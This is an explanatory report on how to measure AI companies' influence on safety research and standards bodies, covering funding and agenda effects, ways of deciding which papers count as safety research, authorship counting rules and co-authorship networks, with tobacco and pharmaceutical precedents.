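# Measuring industry influence on AI safety research and AI standards bodies

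## What counts as industry influence on research

Industry influence on research is any change that companies cause in what researchers study, how they study it, what they conclude or which findings they publish. Scholars have studied it most closely where companies paid for research on the harms of their own products, as tobacco companies did from the 1950s. Similarly, AI developers (companies that train and sell advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft) now employ, fund and write papers with many of the people who study whether those models are safe.

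### Who does the judging, and what a developer stands to lose

AI developers do some safety research in their own laboratories. University labs also do some, but they depend on grants and on computing power that few universities can afford. Non-profit evaluators, such as METR in California, test models for dangerous abilities and need the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release. Several governments run safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, that test advanced models and study their risks. Standards committees, many of which include company staff, write technical rules for products, often under a private body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Some of these rules have legal effect. EU law presumes that a product complies with the relevant statute if it meets a "harmonised standard" written for that purpose.

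These bodies' findings can be very expensive for a developer. Evidence that a model helps a novice make a weapon may delay a launch, prompt regulation or support a lawsuit. A standard that requires paperwork is cheaper to meet than one that requires outside testing. But a developer also loses if research wrongly concludes that its model is safe, because its customers will then encounter the fault.

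Whether a company would rather know about a harm or hide it depends largely on whether it can fix the harm and stay in business. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, note that many faults are easy to fix or have a cost the company can survive, such as a recall. Asbestos makers could not fix the harm and keep their profits, and they kept quiet for decades. AI probably has problems of both kinds. A developer can retrain a model that gives bad medical advice, and would want to. A finding that nobody can reliably control models above a certain level of ability would threaten the developer's business.

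### Ties, agenda effects and funding effects

People who argue about industry influence often run together three claims that need different evidence.

A **tie** is a recorded link between a researcher or standards body and an AI developer, through money, employment or joint authorship, which anyone with the right records can check. For example, a professor who took a research grant from Google last year has a tie to Google, regardless of what she writes afterward.

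An **agenda effect** occurs when industry support changes which questions researchers study. In 1988, for example, three American cigarette companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which funded research on indoor air. Lisa Bero reports in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that 70% of the projects the centre funded after peer review dealt with pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Such studies can be sound and still help to draw attention away from cigarettes. A board of tobacco executives approved a separate set of the centre's projects. Almost two-thirds of those concerned second-hand smoke, and some later served as evidence at government hearings.

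A **funding effect** is a tendency of sponsored studies to reach results or conclusions that suit the sponsor. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* adds the common condition that the association must hold regardless of the quality of the studies' methods. For example, 29 of 31 research reviews by authors with tobacco industry affiliations concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of 75 reviews by other authors.

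It also matters whether a study's results or its conclusions are slanted. Bero observed, in a talk summarised in the National Academies' *Do Sponsoring Organizations Influence Research?* (2023), that systematic reviews and health guidelines draw on a study's results, while journalists and hurried readers tend to pick up its conclusions. A paper with accurate results but slanted conclusions can therefore mislead most of the people who hear about it.

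A tie may come with neither effect. An agenda effect can also exist without a funding effect, if every sponsored study is honest but the questions nobody paid for go unanswered. Both effects are causal, and a difference between two groups of papers doesn't establish causation. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) found ties in 49% of 295 papers. The tied papers clustered in research on how users share misinformation and were scarce in research on how platforms work. An agenda effect would produce this pattern, but the researchers write that they cannot definitively show that industry money redirected attention. They are right to be careful, since companies may instead support people who already study what suits them (industrial selection).

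### Counting papers and comparing groups

Most attempts to measure influence start with bibliometrics, the statistical study of publication records. Researchers list the papers on a subject, look up each author's employer and each paper's funders in a database such as OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, and match those names against a list of companies. They can then count the papers with a company employee as an author or a company as a funder, and check whether those papers differ in topic from the rest or are cited more.

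*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* applies the method to cigarette makers. It identifies China's state tobacco company as by far the industry's largest supporter of research, and finds that about a third of papers with tobacco-affiliated authors also had tobacco grants. The paper limits the ranking to undisguised funding. Tobacco companies have long paid for research through third-party organisations, and a count of the names printed on papers will miss that money.

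Counting industry ties mostly requires good records. Comparing papers' conclusions takes a little arithmetic, which readers often get wrong. In a hypothetical example, 200 papers assess the safety of a product, and companies sponsored half of them.

| | Favourable to the product | Unfavourable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored papers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Independent papers | 40 | 60 | 100 |

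The **risk ratio** is the share of sponsored papers that are favourable divided by the share of independent papers that are. Here it is 80% divided by 40%, or 2, so sponsored papers are twice as likely to be favourable. The **odds ratio** compares odds, which are the number of favourable papers divided by the number of unfavourable ones. The odds are 80/20 = 4 for sponsored papers and 40/60 = 0.67 for independent ones, so the odds ratio is 6. Both ratios are correct, but only the risk ratio can be described as "times as likely". The two are nearly equal when the outcome is rare. If 2 in 100 sponsored papers and 1 in 100 independent papers were favourable, the risk ratio would be 2 and the odds ratio 2.02. The gap grows as the outcome becomes more common, and the odds ratio is always further from 1.

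Odds ratios persist because logistic regression, a standard way to adjust a yes-or-no outcome for other factors, produces them. The passive smoking reviews come from *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), by Deborah Barnes and Bero. After adjusting for quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, they found an odds ratio of 88.4 for industry affiliation. The BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) reported this as "88 times more likely", and Bero has since used much the same wording. The raw counts give shares of 94% and 13%, a risk ratio of about 7.

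A sevenfold difference is still huge. The adjusted figure of 88 is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5, which is unsurprising when only two industry-affiliated reviews reached the other conclusion. Using 88 as the typical size of a funding effect in AI would misread the statistic and generalize from an extreme case.

### From tobacco to technology companies

This literature is mainly about tobacco, but the sugar industry organized its research funding earlier. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, American sugar companies set up a research foundation in 1943, eleven years before cigarette makers created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. The committee hired the sugar foundation's first scientific director. Cigarette makers publicly said its purpose was to fund independent research on smoking and lung cancer. Internal papers show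 that they wanted it for public relations, and from 1966 their lawyers made many of the funding decisions directly.

The tobacco industry's internal documents changed the study of industry influence by letting scholars read in company memos the motives they could previously only suspect from comparing published studies. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first research on these documents to 1995, and a legal settlement in 1998 released millions more. Scholars also learned that the industry had worked on standards as well as papers. Bero recounts that an industry research centre gathered the evidence for ISO's standards on measuring tar and nicotine and proposed the standards that ISO adopted. Tobacco companies also supplied data to an American committee on ventilation, whose standard then dealt with comfort and ignored the health effects of second-hand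 smoke.

Research on medicines developed the statistical methods for measuring industry influence. Many trials address the same question about the same drug and report a measured outcome, so a reviewer can compare sponsored trials with independent ones almost like for like. The best-known example is a review by Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. Bero and her colleagues also used court documents to study trials of gabapentin, a drug that its maker tested against nerve pain. They found that a cluster of trials with statistically insignificant results had gone unpublished, and that in some published trials a statistically significant outcome had replaced the one the researchers originally planned to report.

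Research on food companies focused more on how industry affects which questions get studied. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites an analysis of projects sponsored by the food industry, in which 40% concerned lack of exercise and 10% concerned highly processed food. Industry can also influence research by withholding findings. In the late 1970s, scientists at the oil company Exxon made accurate projections of global warming, but the company kept the evidence to itself.

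*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), presented at an AI ethics conference in 2021, compares the behaviour of large technology companies with that of tobacco companies. Abdalla and Abdalla also searched the online CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for links to 14 companies, including OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose research funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received money from at least one of the companies. Among professors with a paper on AI ethics, the figure was 19 of 33 (58%). It rose to 32 of 33 when they also counted doctoral funding and past jobs, including internships.

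These percentages leave out everyone whose funding the authors could not establish. Including the other 16 ethics researchers lowers the 58% to 39%, so the data don't establish the paper's claim that a majority of AI ethics faculty look to these companies for money. The paper's tables also show that among all professors working on AI, 48 of 83 had company funding, which is again 58%. Those who wrote about ethics were therefore no more likely to have this money than their colleagues in AI generally. The figures give little reason to think that companies singled out their critics for funding, but they don't show what effect the money had on those who received it.

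Abdalla and Abdalla don't allege a plot. They write that litigation produced documents showing what tobacco companies intended, and that no such documents existed for technology companies. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, since most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that they chose it partly to provoke. Early readers had told them that peer review would catch any bias, and they use the tobacco case to remind such readers that medical journals had peer review too. Mohamed Abdalla, the first author, disclosed a past internship at Google, which counts as an industry tie under the paper's broadest measure.

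The 2025 paper by Bak-Coleman and colleagues focuses more on how influence would work. Companies can withhold internal findings, publish only the flattering ones, fund sympathetic academics, or grant and refuse access to data. They can also shape a study's design, which the paper illustrates with two studies involving Meta, the owner of Facebook. An internal study of Facebook's benefits treated a result as significant if its p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong arising by chance, was below 0.1. A later collaboration with academics tested whether leaving the platform changed how people voted in 2020. It found a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for testing many outcomes, the p-value rose to 0.076, so the study counted the result as no effect, although it would have been significant under the internal study's 0.1 threshold.

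Such corrections are good practice when a study tests many outcomes, so the contrast proves less than it seems to. It does show how much researchers can influence a result through choices that look honest. The paper's broader claim, that industry manipulation of this research is "already well underway", rests on selected cases rather than a systematic count, and most of the cases concern social media. Some apply to AI better than others. Outsiders can question a commercial AI model far more easily than they can see what Facebook shows its users, but they cannot see the model's training data or the developer's unpublished tests.

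### The case for industry involvement

AI developers control the models and most of the computing power needed to train and study them, and they employ a large share of the people who understand them. An outside researcher can't examine the inner workings of a closed model without the company's permission. Excluding developers from safety research would leave outside researchers guessing about the most important systems and cut them off from the only people who can act on a finding immediately.

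Critics of industry influence largely accept some collaboration with companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject an "absolute firewall" between companies and universities, because collaboration gives academics data they would not otherwise get and helps their ideas reach products. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical work is nearly impossible without access that companies control. They would tolerate company funding for technical problems, but insist that anyone who studies a technology's effects on society be financially independent of companies. This distinction is hard to apply to AI safety research, because testing whether a model deceives its users is both a technical problem and a judgement on the product.

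But the argument from expertise has a poor precedent. When the US National Cancer Institute set out to develop a less hazardous cigarette, it invited tobacco companies onto the planning committee because they knew the product and because it assumed they wanted safer cigarettes. The companies' technical knowledge was a sound reason to invite them, but it could not confirm the institute's guess about their motives.

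An industry tie is also weak evidence that a particular study is wrong. Bero, a critic of the tobacco industry, finds no consistent link between industry sponsorship and poor methods. Scholars also disagree about the broader effect on universities. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* lists studies that found academic agendas skewed towards private needs and others that found no significant skew. Reviewers can sometimes check whether industry-funded studies change a result. The Cochrane review *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* includes studies with tobacco or vaping industry funding, because Cochrane's rules admit studies regardless of who funded them. When the reviewers repeated the analysis without those studies, they reached the same conclusions. This check requires enough independent studies to support a conclusion, and there may be none on questions that only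 a developer's staff can investigate.

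## Deciding which papers are AI safety research

Counting industry ties in AI safety research requires a list of safety papers, and nobody keeps an official one. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that the field has no main journal and that the sites where researchers post papers have no category for it. Researchers must therefore decide what counts as a safety paper before they can calculate what share have a company author. Different decisions have produced samples ranging from about 2,000 papers to more than 50,000.

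### Keyword search

The simplest method is to write a list of terms and keep every paper whose title or abstract contains one. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) did this with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences. Its 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics terms came from surveys of the two fields. The search returned 11,831 papers.

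**Recall** is the share of safety papers that such a filter finds, and **precision** is the share of the papers it returns that are about safety. Roytburg and Miller tested their terms on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, a third on safety, a third on ethics and a third on neither. Recall was 90.67%, but the terms also flagged 41.3% of the papers that were not about safety.

The known safety papers came from the same surveys that supplied the terms, which inflates the recall. The false alarm rate seems too high to apply to ordinary papers, since only 13% of papers from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, contained any term from either list. The test may have counted ethics papers that use safety vocabulary as false alarms.

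Deciding which papers are AI safety research is hard mostly because the field's search terms are common words with other meanings. "Alignment" can mean making a model follow human values or lining up two images, as Silva (2026) points out in *Whose Safety?*. Searching for an ambiguous term returns irrelevant papers, but leaving it out misses safety papers, so most researchers use keywords only as a first pass. Roytburg and Miller used a language model to filter their 11,831 papers, which left 6,442. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) searched for words as common as "bias" and "adversarial", then relied on people to read the abstracts.

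### Citation clusters

Papers on the same problem tend to cite the same earlier work, even when they use different words. CSET's Map of Science uses this to sort the world's research into clusters of papers linked by citations. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked there for work on making models robust, making them understandable and teaching them what people want. They narrowed the map down in three steps:

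1. They kept the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained one of their keywords and at least half the papers were about AI.
2. They read 20 to 30 titles from each and dropped clusters on subjects such as spelling correction and health records, which left 13.
3. They read a random sample of abstracts from each of those and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

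The sample includes every paper in a selected cluster, even the irrelevant ones. By Toner and Acharya's estimates, at least 2,400 of the 15,197 papers were not safety research. Those estimates are rough. For one cluster, the share of relevant papers is 81% in the main text and 56% in the appendix. The method also misses safety papers that mostly cite ordinary machine learning research, because they end up in other clusters.

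The largest cluster, with 29% of the papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. A company share calculated from this sample would therefore largely reflect who worked on that one problem. No one can repeat the exercise exactly, because CSET rebuilt the map before the brief came out and the original clusters no longer exist.

### Classification by a language model

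Language models are now cheap enough to read every abstract, so researchers can skip the keywords. The AI Safety Research Tracker, released in 2026 with its data, code and prompts, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, from 2019 onwards. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes:

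- AI safety, meaning risks from the most advanced models and from models that pursue the wrong goals
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety class.

| Conference year | Safety share | Classed as safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
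| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The model then scored how central safety is to each safety paper on a seven-point rubric and assigned the paper one of 17 topics. Several topics concern how models work and how to train them: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment training, agent foundations and scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people struggle to check). Others concern attack and defence: adversarial robustness, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), safeguards, monitoring and control (limiting the damage from a model that doesn't follow instructions). Others cover specific dangers: dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming and deception, biological risk, multi-agent safety and model organisms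 (models that researchers train to misbehave). The remaining topics are policy and governance, strategy and forecasting, and AI welfare. The full texts were searched separately for organisations and funders.

Three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, so an average over the whole period mostly describes those two years. A single paper would change the company share for 2019 by 11 percentage points.

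The tracker leaves out workshop papers, preprints (papers posted without peer review), reports and blog posts, which its creators regard as a large part of the field. They therefore present it as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research. It doesn't score how much a paper bears on the gravest risks, because they found language models poor at judging this. They consider the border between safety and the neighbouring classes fuzzy, so they publish the model's reasoning for every paper to let others dispute it. But the announcement gives no precision or recall, so it's hard to say how many of the 2,328 papers a careful human reader would also class as safety research.

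Silva did test the labels in a similar study of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The safety share there rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, close to the tracker's figures for those years. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both projects used DeepSeek models and similar definitions of safety. Silva chose to keep doubtful cases in a first pass, which found 3,172 safety papers. A second pass removed papers in which safety was only a side note, and this stricter rule cut the sample by almost a third, to 2,182.

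A second model, from another company, repeated the labeling on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper concerned safety or ethics, and 85% of the time on whether that concern was central. Because most papers were judged central, the models would often agree on that question by chance, and a score that corrects for chance was only 0.46 out of 1. One of the researchers then reviewed the disagreements and sided with the original labels in 96 of 131 cases. Reviewing only disagreements can't identify papers that both models got wrong.

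### How missed papers distort a company's share

A classifier can miss some safety papers without distorting a measure of industry ties, provided it misses papers with and without those ties at the same rate. Suppose one company wrote 100 of 1,000 safety papers, or 10%. If the classifier finds 80% of the company's papers and 80% of the others, it finds 80 and 720, and the company's share is still 10%. But if it finds only 50% of the company's papers, the counts are 50 and 720, and the share drops to 6.5%. Overall recall is then 77%, too close to 80% to reveal the error.

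If the classifier also wrongly includes 200 papers that aren't about safety, and only two of them come from the company, the company's measured share falls further, to 5.4%.

A dispute over a catalogue of AI companies' safety research shows how recall can differ between companies. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) compiled the catalogue, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, from papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They checked the companies' websites and searched arXiv, the main site for AI preprints, for papers with certain words in the title and a company employee as first author. They found 80 papers, including some that a coding error had left out of an earlier version, and used a language model to help sort them by topic.

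Commenting on a forum post about the catalogue by Stein-Perlman (2024), *IAPS*, Arthur Conmy of DeepMind's interpretability team objected that the catalogue missed about half of the team's papers. He also thought the automated labels had put two papers under the wrong topic, but Oscar Delaney replied that the human reviewers had already moved both. Better labelling wouldn't have helped with the missing papers, because the language model was never given them. Most had none of the search words in their titles, and DeepMind's website didn't link to them.

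Conmy also noticed that the catalogue included Anthropic's informal research updates but left out DeepMind blog posts of a similar standard. Delaney explained that he had let each company decide what to call a paper, and Anthropic listed the updates as papers on its website. He declined to add the DeepMind posts because changing the list for one company would be inconsistent. That's a fair reason, but under this rule a company can increase its share by listing more of its work as papers on its website.

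A better remedy is to measure recall for each company separately. A researcher can list known papers from staff members' personal pages, check what fraction of them the search found, and divide the company's count by that fraction. In the example above, dividing 50 papers by a recall of 50% gives the true count of 100.

### The Emerging Technology Observatory's broader count

ETO describes its definition as "broad by design". It covers research that helps AI systems work as intended with few harmful side effects in real use. This includes work on robustness, explainability and unwanted bias, as well as alignment with human values. It leaves out most work on privacy and public policy, and arguments about what fairness ought to mean.

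The samples are correspondingly large. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Each total was about 2% of all AI research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* introduced the latest figures in 2026, covering 2019 to 2024. They include 11,829 articles with American authors, which is 21% of the total and implies roughly 56,000 articles in all. That is 24 times the tracker's sample, mostly because ETO searches journals and preprints as well as conferences, and partly because the definitions differ.

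ETO staff read 2,806 titles and abstracts and marked each as safety research or not, to build a classifier. A second person independently marked 256 of them and agreed 75% of the time. ETO's *Documentation* reports that the classifier, which uses statistical patterns learned from these and other papers, has 73.1% precision and 79.8% recall. Software trained on people's judgements can hardly do much better than this if people disagree about a quarter of the papers.

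The precision may well be lower in practice. ETO chose many of its test articles because they seemed likely to be about safety, and precision falls when safety papers are rarer. For example, a filter might find 90% of safety papers and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. In a test set of 500 safety papers and 500 others, it would return 450 safety papers and 25 others, a precision of 95%. In a collection where only 20 of 1,000 papers are about safety, it would return 18 safety papers and 49 others, a precision of 27%.

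The broad definition changes which companies appear important. ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes IBM and Robert Bosch, a German engineering company, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A measure of industry influence built on this sample would give a lot of weight to companies like Bosch, which makes car parts, and little to two of the companies whose models most worry safety researchers.

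Changes to a database can also look like changes in the world. The American share of ETO's safety articles fell from 40% to 30% to 21% over its three releases, partly because output grew faster in China and India. But the number of American articles also fell between the last two releases, from about 13,500 to 11,829, even though the period covered moved forward by only one year and American output was growing. ETO had also changed its data sources and the software that matches authors to organisations, so part of the fall must come from those changes. A company's share could easily shift for the same reason.

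### What conference samples leave out

Conference papers are convenient because they have passed peer review and come in complete lists. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they lack peer review, and to avoid counting the same work twice. But a sample of conference papers leaves out whole kinds of safety research, and some kinds are much more likely than others to come from companies.

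**System cards** are the clearest case. Developers publish them with a new model to report the safety tests they ran on it, so leaving them out understates industry's share of the published evidence about particular products. This matters because conferences contain little work of that sort. In Silva's sample, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt with the subjects on which a bad result could delay a launch, which are control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, and biological risk.

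**Unpublished work** biases the count in the same direction. Delaney and colleagues note that a company may leave a safety method unpublished because it also makes the product better, because foreign governments could use it, or because nobody wants to write it up. Academics also leave work unpublished, but their careers depend on publishing. A count of papers can't show how much is missing. If companies hold back unwelcome results in particular, their published papers will also look more reassuring than their research as a whole.

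It is harder to guess how leaving out preprints and blog posts biases the estimate of companies' share of research. Companies release some of their research only on their own websites, which suggests that a conference sample understates their share. But independent researchers and small non-profits also post a lot of work online without submitting it anywhere, and leaving that work out overstates the companies' share. It makes sense to draw a random sample of online work and check who wrote it.

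Policy research probably has the opposite effect. It tends to appear in law and social science journals, and few of its authors are likely to work for the companies they propose to regulate, so a sample without it would overstate industry's share of safety research, broadly defined.

### Whether fairness and ethics count as safety

Much of the disagreement about definitions is over whether to include research on discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms that AI already causes. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* includes it because any effort to reduce harm from AI, whether immediate or distant, is safety work. People use the word "safety" the same way about cars and medicines. Silva goes further and argues that defining safety narrowly, so as to exclude this research, means deciding whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose as mere bias. Silva still uses the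 narrow definition to sort papers because it matches the rules AI developers use to decide when a risk requires action.

The argument for counting safety and ethics papers separately is that they come from largely different research communities. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of co-author links were between people in the same group. Some ethics researchers think that talk of extinction distracts from present injustice, while some engineers find ethics recommendations too vague to build into a model. If companies also employ or fund the two groups at different rates, a single combined percentage would not show the rate for either group.

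The strictest definition counts a paper only if it was motivated by concern about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. *RAFT* (2021), a test for text-classifying software, uses this definition in one of its tasks. The task excludes papers that someone would probably have written anyway, a judgement the instructions call "inherently subjective". This definition is a poor one for measuring industry influence because a company's motives are among the things in dispute. For example, training models on human feedback began as safety research but also makes chatbots more useful, and a company has good reason to emphasise safety.

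Classifying abstracts doesn't fully solve this problem, because authors write their own abstracts. A company that describes ordinary product work in the language of safety will raise its measured share of safety research.

Counting ethics papers as safety research can greatly change the measured industry share. Silva found 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers, so including ethics nearly triples the sample. If, hypothetically, 40% of safety papers and 20% of ethics papers had a company author, the industry share would be 40% for safety papers alone and 27% with ethics papers included.

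Pooling safety and ethics papers can even create a trend. Silva's sample has 34 safety and 318 ethics papers from 2020, and 1,282 safety and 1,213 ethics papers from 2025. If the same invented rates apply in both years, the combined industry share rises from 22% to 30%, although company involvement hasn't changed in either field. A study that pools the two should also report each field separately before claiming that industry's role is growing.

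## Measuring authorship ties

The easiest industry tie to count is an author who works for an AI developer, because papers list their authors' employers. Researchers still have to turn those listings into data and decide how to credit papers written by several organisations, a choice that alone can more than double a company's total.

### Matching authors to employers

Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the matching process for 20,549 papers from two AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, held between 2010 and 2023. It had four steps:

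1. Software read each PDF and extracted the text that seemed to name an author's institution. This produced 25,581 different strings, many of which were the same name mixed up with departments and addresses.
2. A second program compared each string with the Research Organization Registry, a public list of institutions. It found a confident match for 22,408 strings, which turned out to refer to only 2,648 institutions.
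3. The registry gives each institution a type, such as education, government, non-profit or company. Yamauchi and Katsurai treated companies as industry and everything else as academia.
4. For names without a match, they combined a keyword rule, a web search and a trained classifier. When these disagreed, people looked the institution up. They checked 1,842 names in about 35 hours.

Most researchers skip this work and take authors' employers from a database, but databases have large gaps. *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) used Microsoft Academic Graph, a since-discontinued index that recorded no employer for more than half of the authors. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) had to collect Anthropic's papers from the company's website because the OpenAlex index contained none.

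Counts also depend on whether **subsidiaries** are combined with their parent companies. Yamauchi and Katsurai list Microsoft Research Asia, with 612 papers written jointly with academics, separately from the rest of Microsoft, with 407. Alibaba has 544. Combining the two Microsoft entries would give up to 1,019 papers, nearly twice Alibaba's total. Färber and Tampakis, like Strauss and colleagues, count DeepMind as part of Google. That makes sense for measuring what a parent company could influence, but it hides how much of the work comes from DeepMind.

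Classifying organisations by type can also mislead. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and added a for-profit company in 2019. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues, 2023) still describes it as a non-profit, and includes non-profits in its academic category. Under such a scheme, a leading developer's papers can be counted as academic. It's safer to check authors' affiliations against a list of named developers.

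Some authors have two employers. Strauss and colleagues assign each author to one institution and give priority to the eleven they studied, so someone with posts at Google and Oxford counts entirely as Google. Färber and Tampakis counted both employers, but out of tens of thousands of papers they found only 18 with an author at both a university and a company. That is so few that the database probably recorded only one employer for many people who had two.

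**Interns** are even harder to classify, because a doctoral student who does research during a summer at a company may list the company, the university or both. Some papers mention the internship only in a footnote, which software that reads the affiliation line will miss. Unless researchers set a rule for classifying interns and search for these footnotes, their count will depend on which affiliations each student chose to list.

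### Counting a shared paper

Suppose five people write a paper. One works at DeepMind, and the other four, including the project leader, work at a university. How much credit DeepMind gets for the paper depends on the counting rule.

| Rule | What it does | Credit to DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Full counting | Gives one paper to every organisation named | 1 |
| Fractional counting | Divides the paper equally among its authors | 0.2 |
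| Lead organisation | Gives the paper only to the organisation that led it | 0 |

If the DeepMind author also had a university post, a study could split that person's share and give DeepMind 0.1.

A fourth rule labels the whole paper instead of crediting each organisation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) marks a reference as industry-affiliated if an AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work for one. The five-author paper would not be marked as industry-affiliated under this rule.

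In the AI Safety Research Tracker, the choice greatly changes both the counts and the ranking. DeepMind is listed as the lead organisation on 42 safety papers, but its staff appear on 107. Ranked by lead organisation, DeepMind comes third, behind MATS (48), a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, and Mila (46), an academic AI institute in Montreal. Companies dominate the ranking by any affiliation, with 74 papers for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

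Part of this difference arises because the tracker's creators deliberately applied a looser standard to non-commercial organisations, an inconsistency they acknowledge. They credited Mila with some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored, but credited a company only if its own staff led the paper. The creators say that counting secondary authors would significantly raise the shares of DeepMind and Anthropic. The data therefore don't establish that Mila led more safety papers than DeepMind.

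The counts by any affiliation avoid this problem, although the creators estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations. The counts for the three companies add up to 232 papers, or about 10% of the roughly 2,300 whose full text was available. This total counts a paper twice if it has authors from two of the companies.

Crediting only the lead organisation tends to reduce industry's share, even when a study applies the rule consistently. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that academics have been first authors of about 80% of joint papers since 2012. A study that assigns each paper to its first author's employer would therefore count about four in five joint papers as academic.

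Fractional counting can have the opposite effect. Strauss and colleagues compared safety and reliability papers from five AI developers and six American universities. Under full counting, the universities had 795 papers and the companies 383. Under fractional counting, the totals were 438 and 255. The companies went from 48 papers for every 100 university papers to 58 because their staff made up about two-thirds of the authors on their papers, compared with 55% for the universities.

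The best counting rule depends on the question. Full counting is suited to measuring how many papers a company could have affected, since a single co-author may be able to soften a conclusion or delay publication. Fractional counting gives a better idea of who did the work, and the lead organisation is the best guide to who chose the topic. A study can report all three from the same data with little extra work.

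A measure of authorship ties should report joint academic and company papers separately. Giziński and colleagues object to sorting papers into two groups, because a paper written entirely inside a company has little in common with a paper by academics, one of whom also has a company job. They use three groups: academic, mixed and company.

### Co-authorship networks

A co-authorship network shows who works with whom, whereas counts treat each paper in isolation. Each researcher is a point, and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller prefer co-authorship to citations for this purpose because they consider writing a paper together direct evidence of collaboration, while a citation is an ambiguous sign of how one researcher viewed another's work.

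*What holds AI safety together?*, a 2026 study by social science doctoral students at Columbia University, applies the method to 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. The students gave each pair of co-authors a link of strength 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of authors on the paper. Each link therefore has a strength of 0.5 in a five-author paper and 0.1 in a 101-author paper. Larger teams still have more weight overall, because each author gains 100 links with a combined strength of 10 from the 101-author paper, but only four links with a combined strength of 2 from the five-author paper.

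The strength of a link between two institutions is ln(1 + a × b), where a and b are the numbers of authors from each. One DeepMind author and four from a single university give ln 5, or 1.61. Two DeepMind authors and three from the university give ln 7, or 1.95, because a more even split creates more pairs of authors from different institutions.

**Centrality** measures how important a point is to the network. The students used two versions:

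- **Betweenness centrality** is high for people who often lie on the shortest chain of co-authors between two others.
- **Eigenvector centrality** is high for institutions with strong links to other well-connected institutions.

Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were the top three producers of the 200 papers, but elite universities had the highest eigenvector centrality. The students conclude that the companies are surprisingly insular. The companies could still be influential, because a company that wrote all its papers alone would have low centrality even if every safety researcher read them.

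The students also found that fewer than 10% of authors had different affiliations on different papers, but these people made up over 60% of the top group for betweenness. They suggest that researchers who move between universities and companies connect the field. That may be true, but the comparison exaggerates it. Someone with only one paper in the sample can't have changed affiliation between papers, and has a betweenness of zero because all their co-authors are already linked to one another. A fairer test would include only people with at least two papers and compare those who moved with those who didn't. Roytburg and Miller dropped authors with a single paper from their network, which left 4,564 of 20,690.

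The sample is also small and hand-picked. The students started from landmark papers and added others from reading lists and online forums, to capture what people in the field regard as its canon. They say the shape of the network depends on which papers they include, and they asked readers for corrections.

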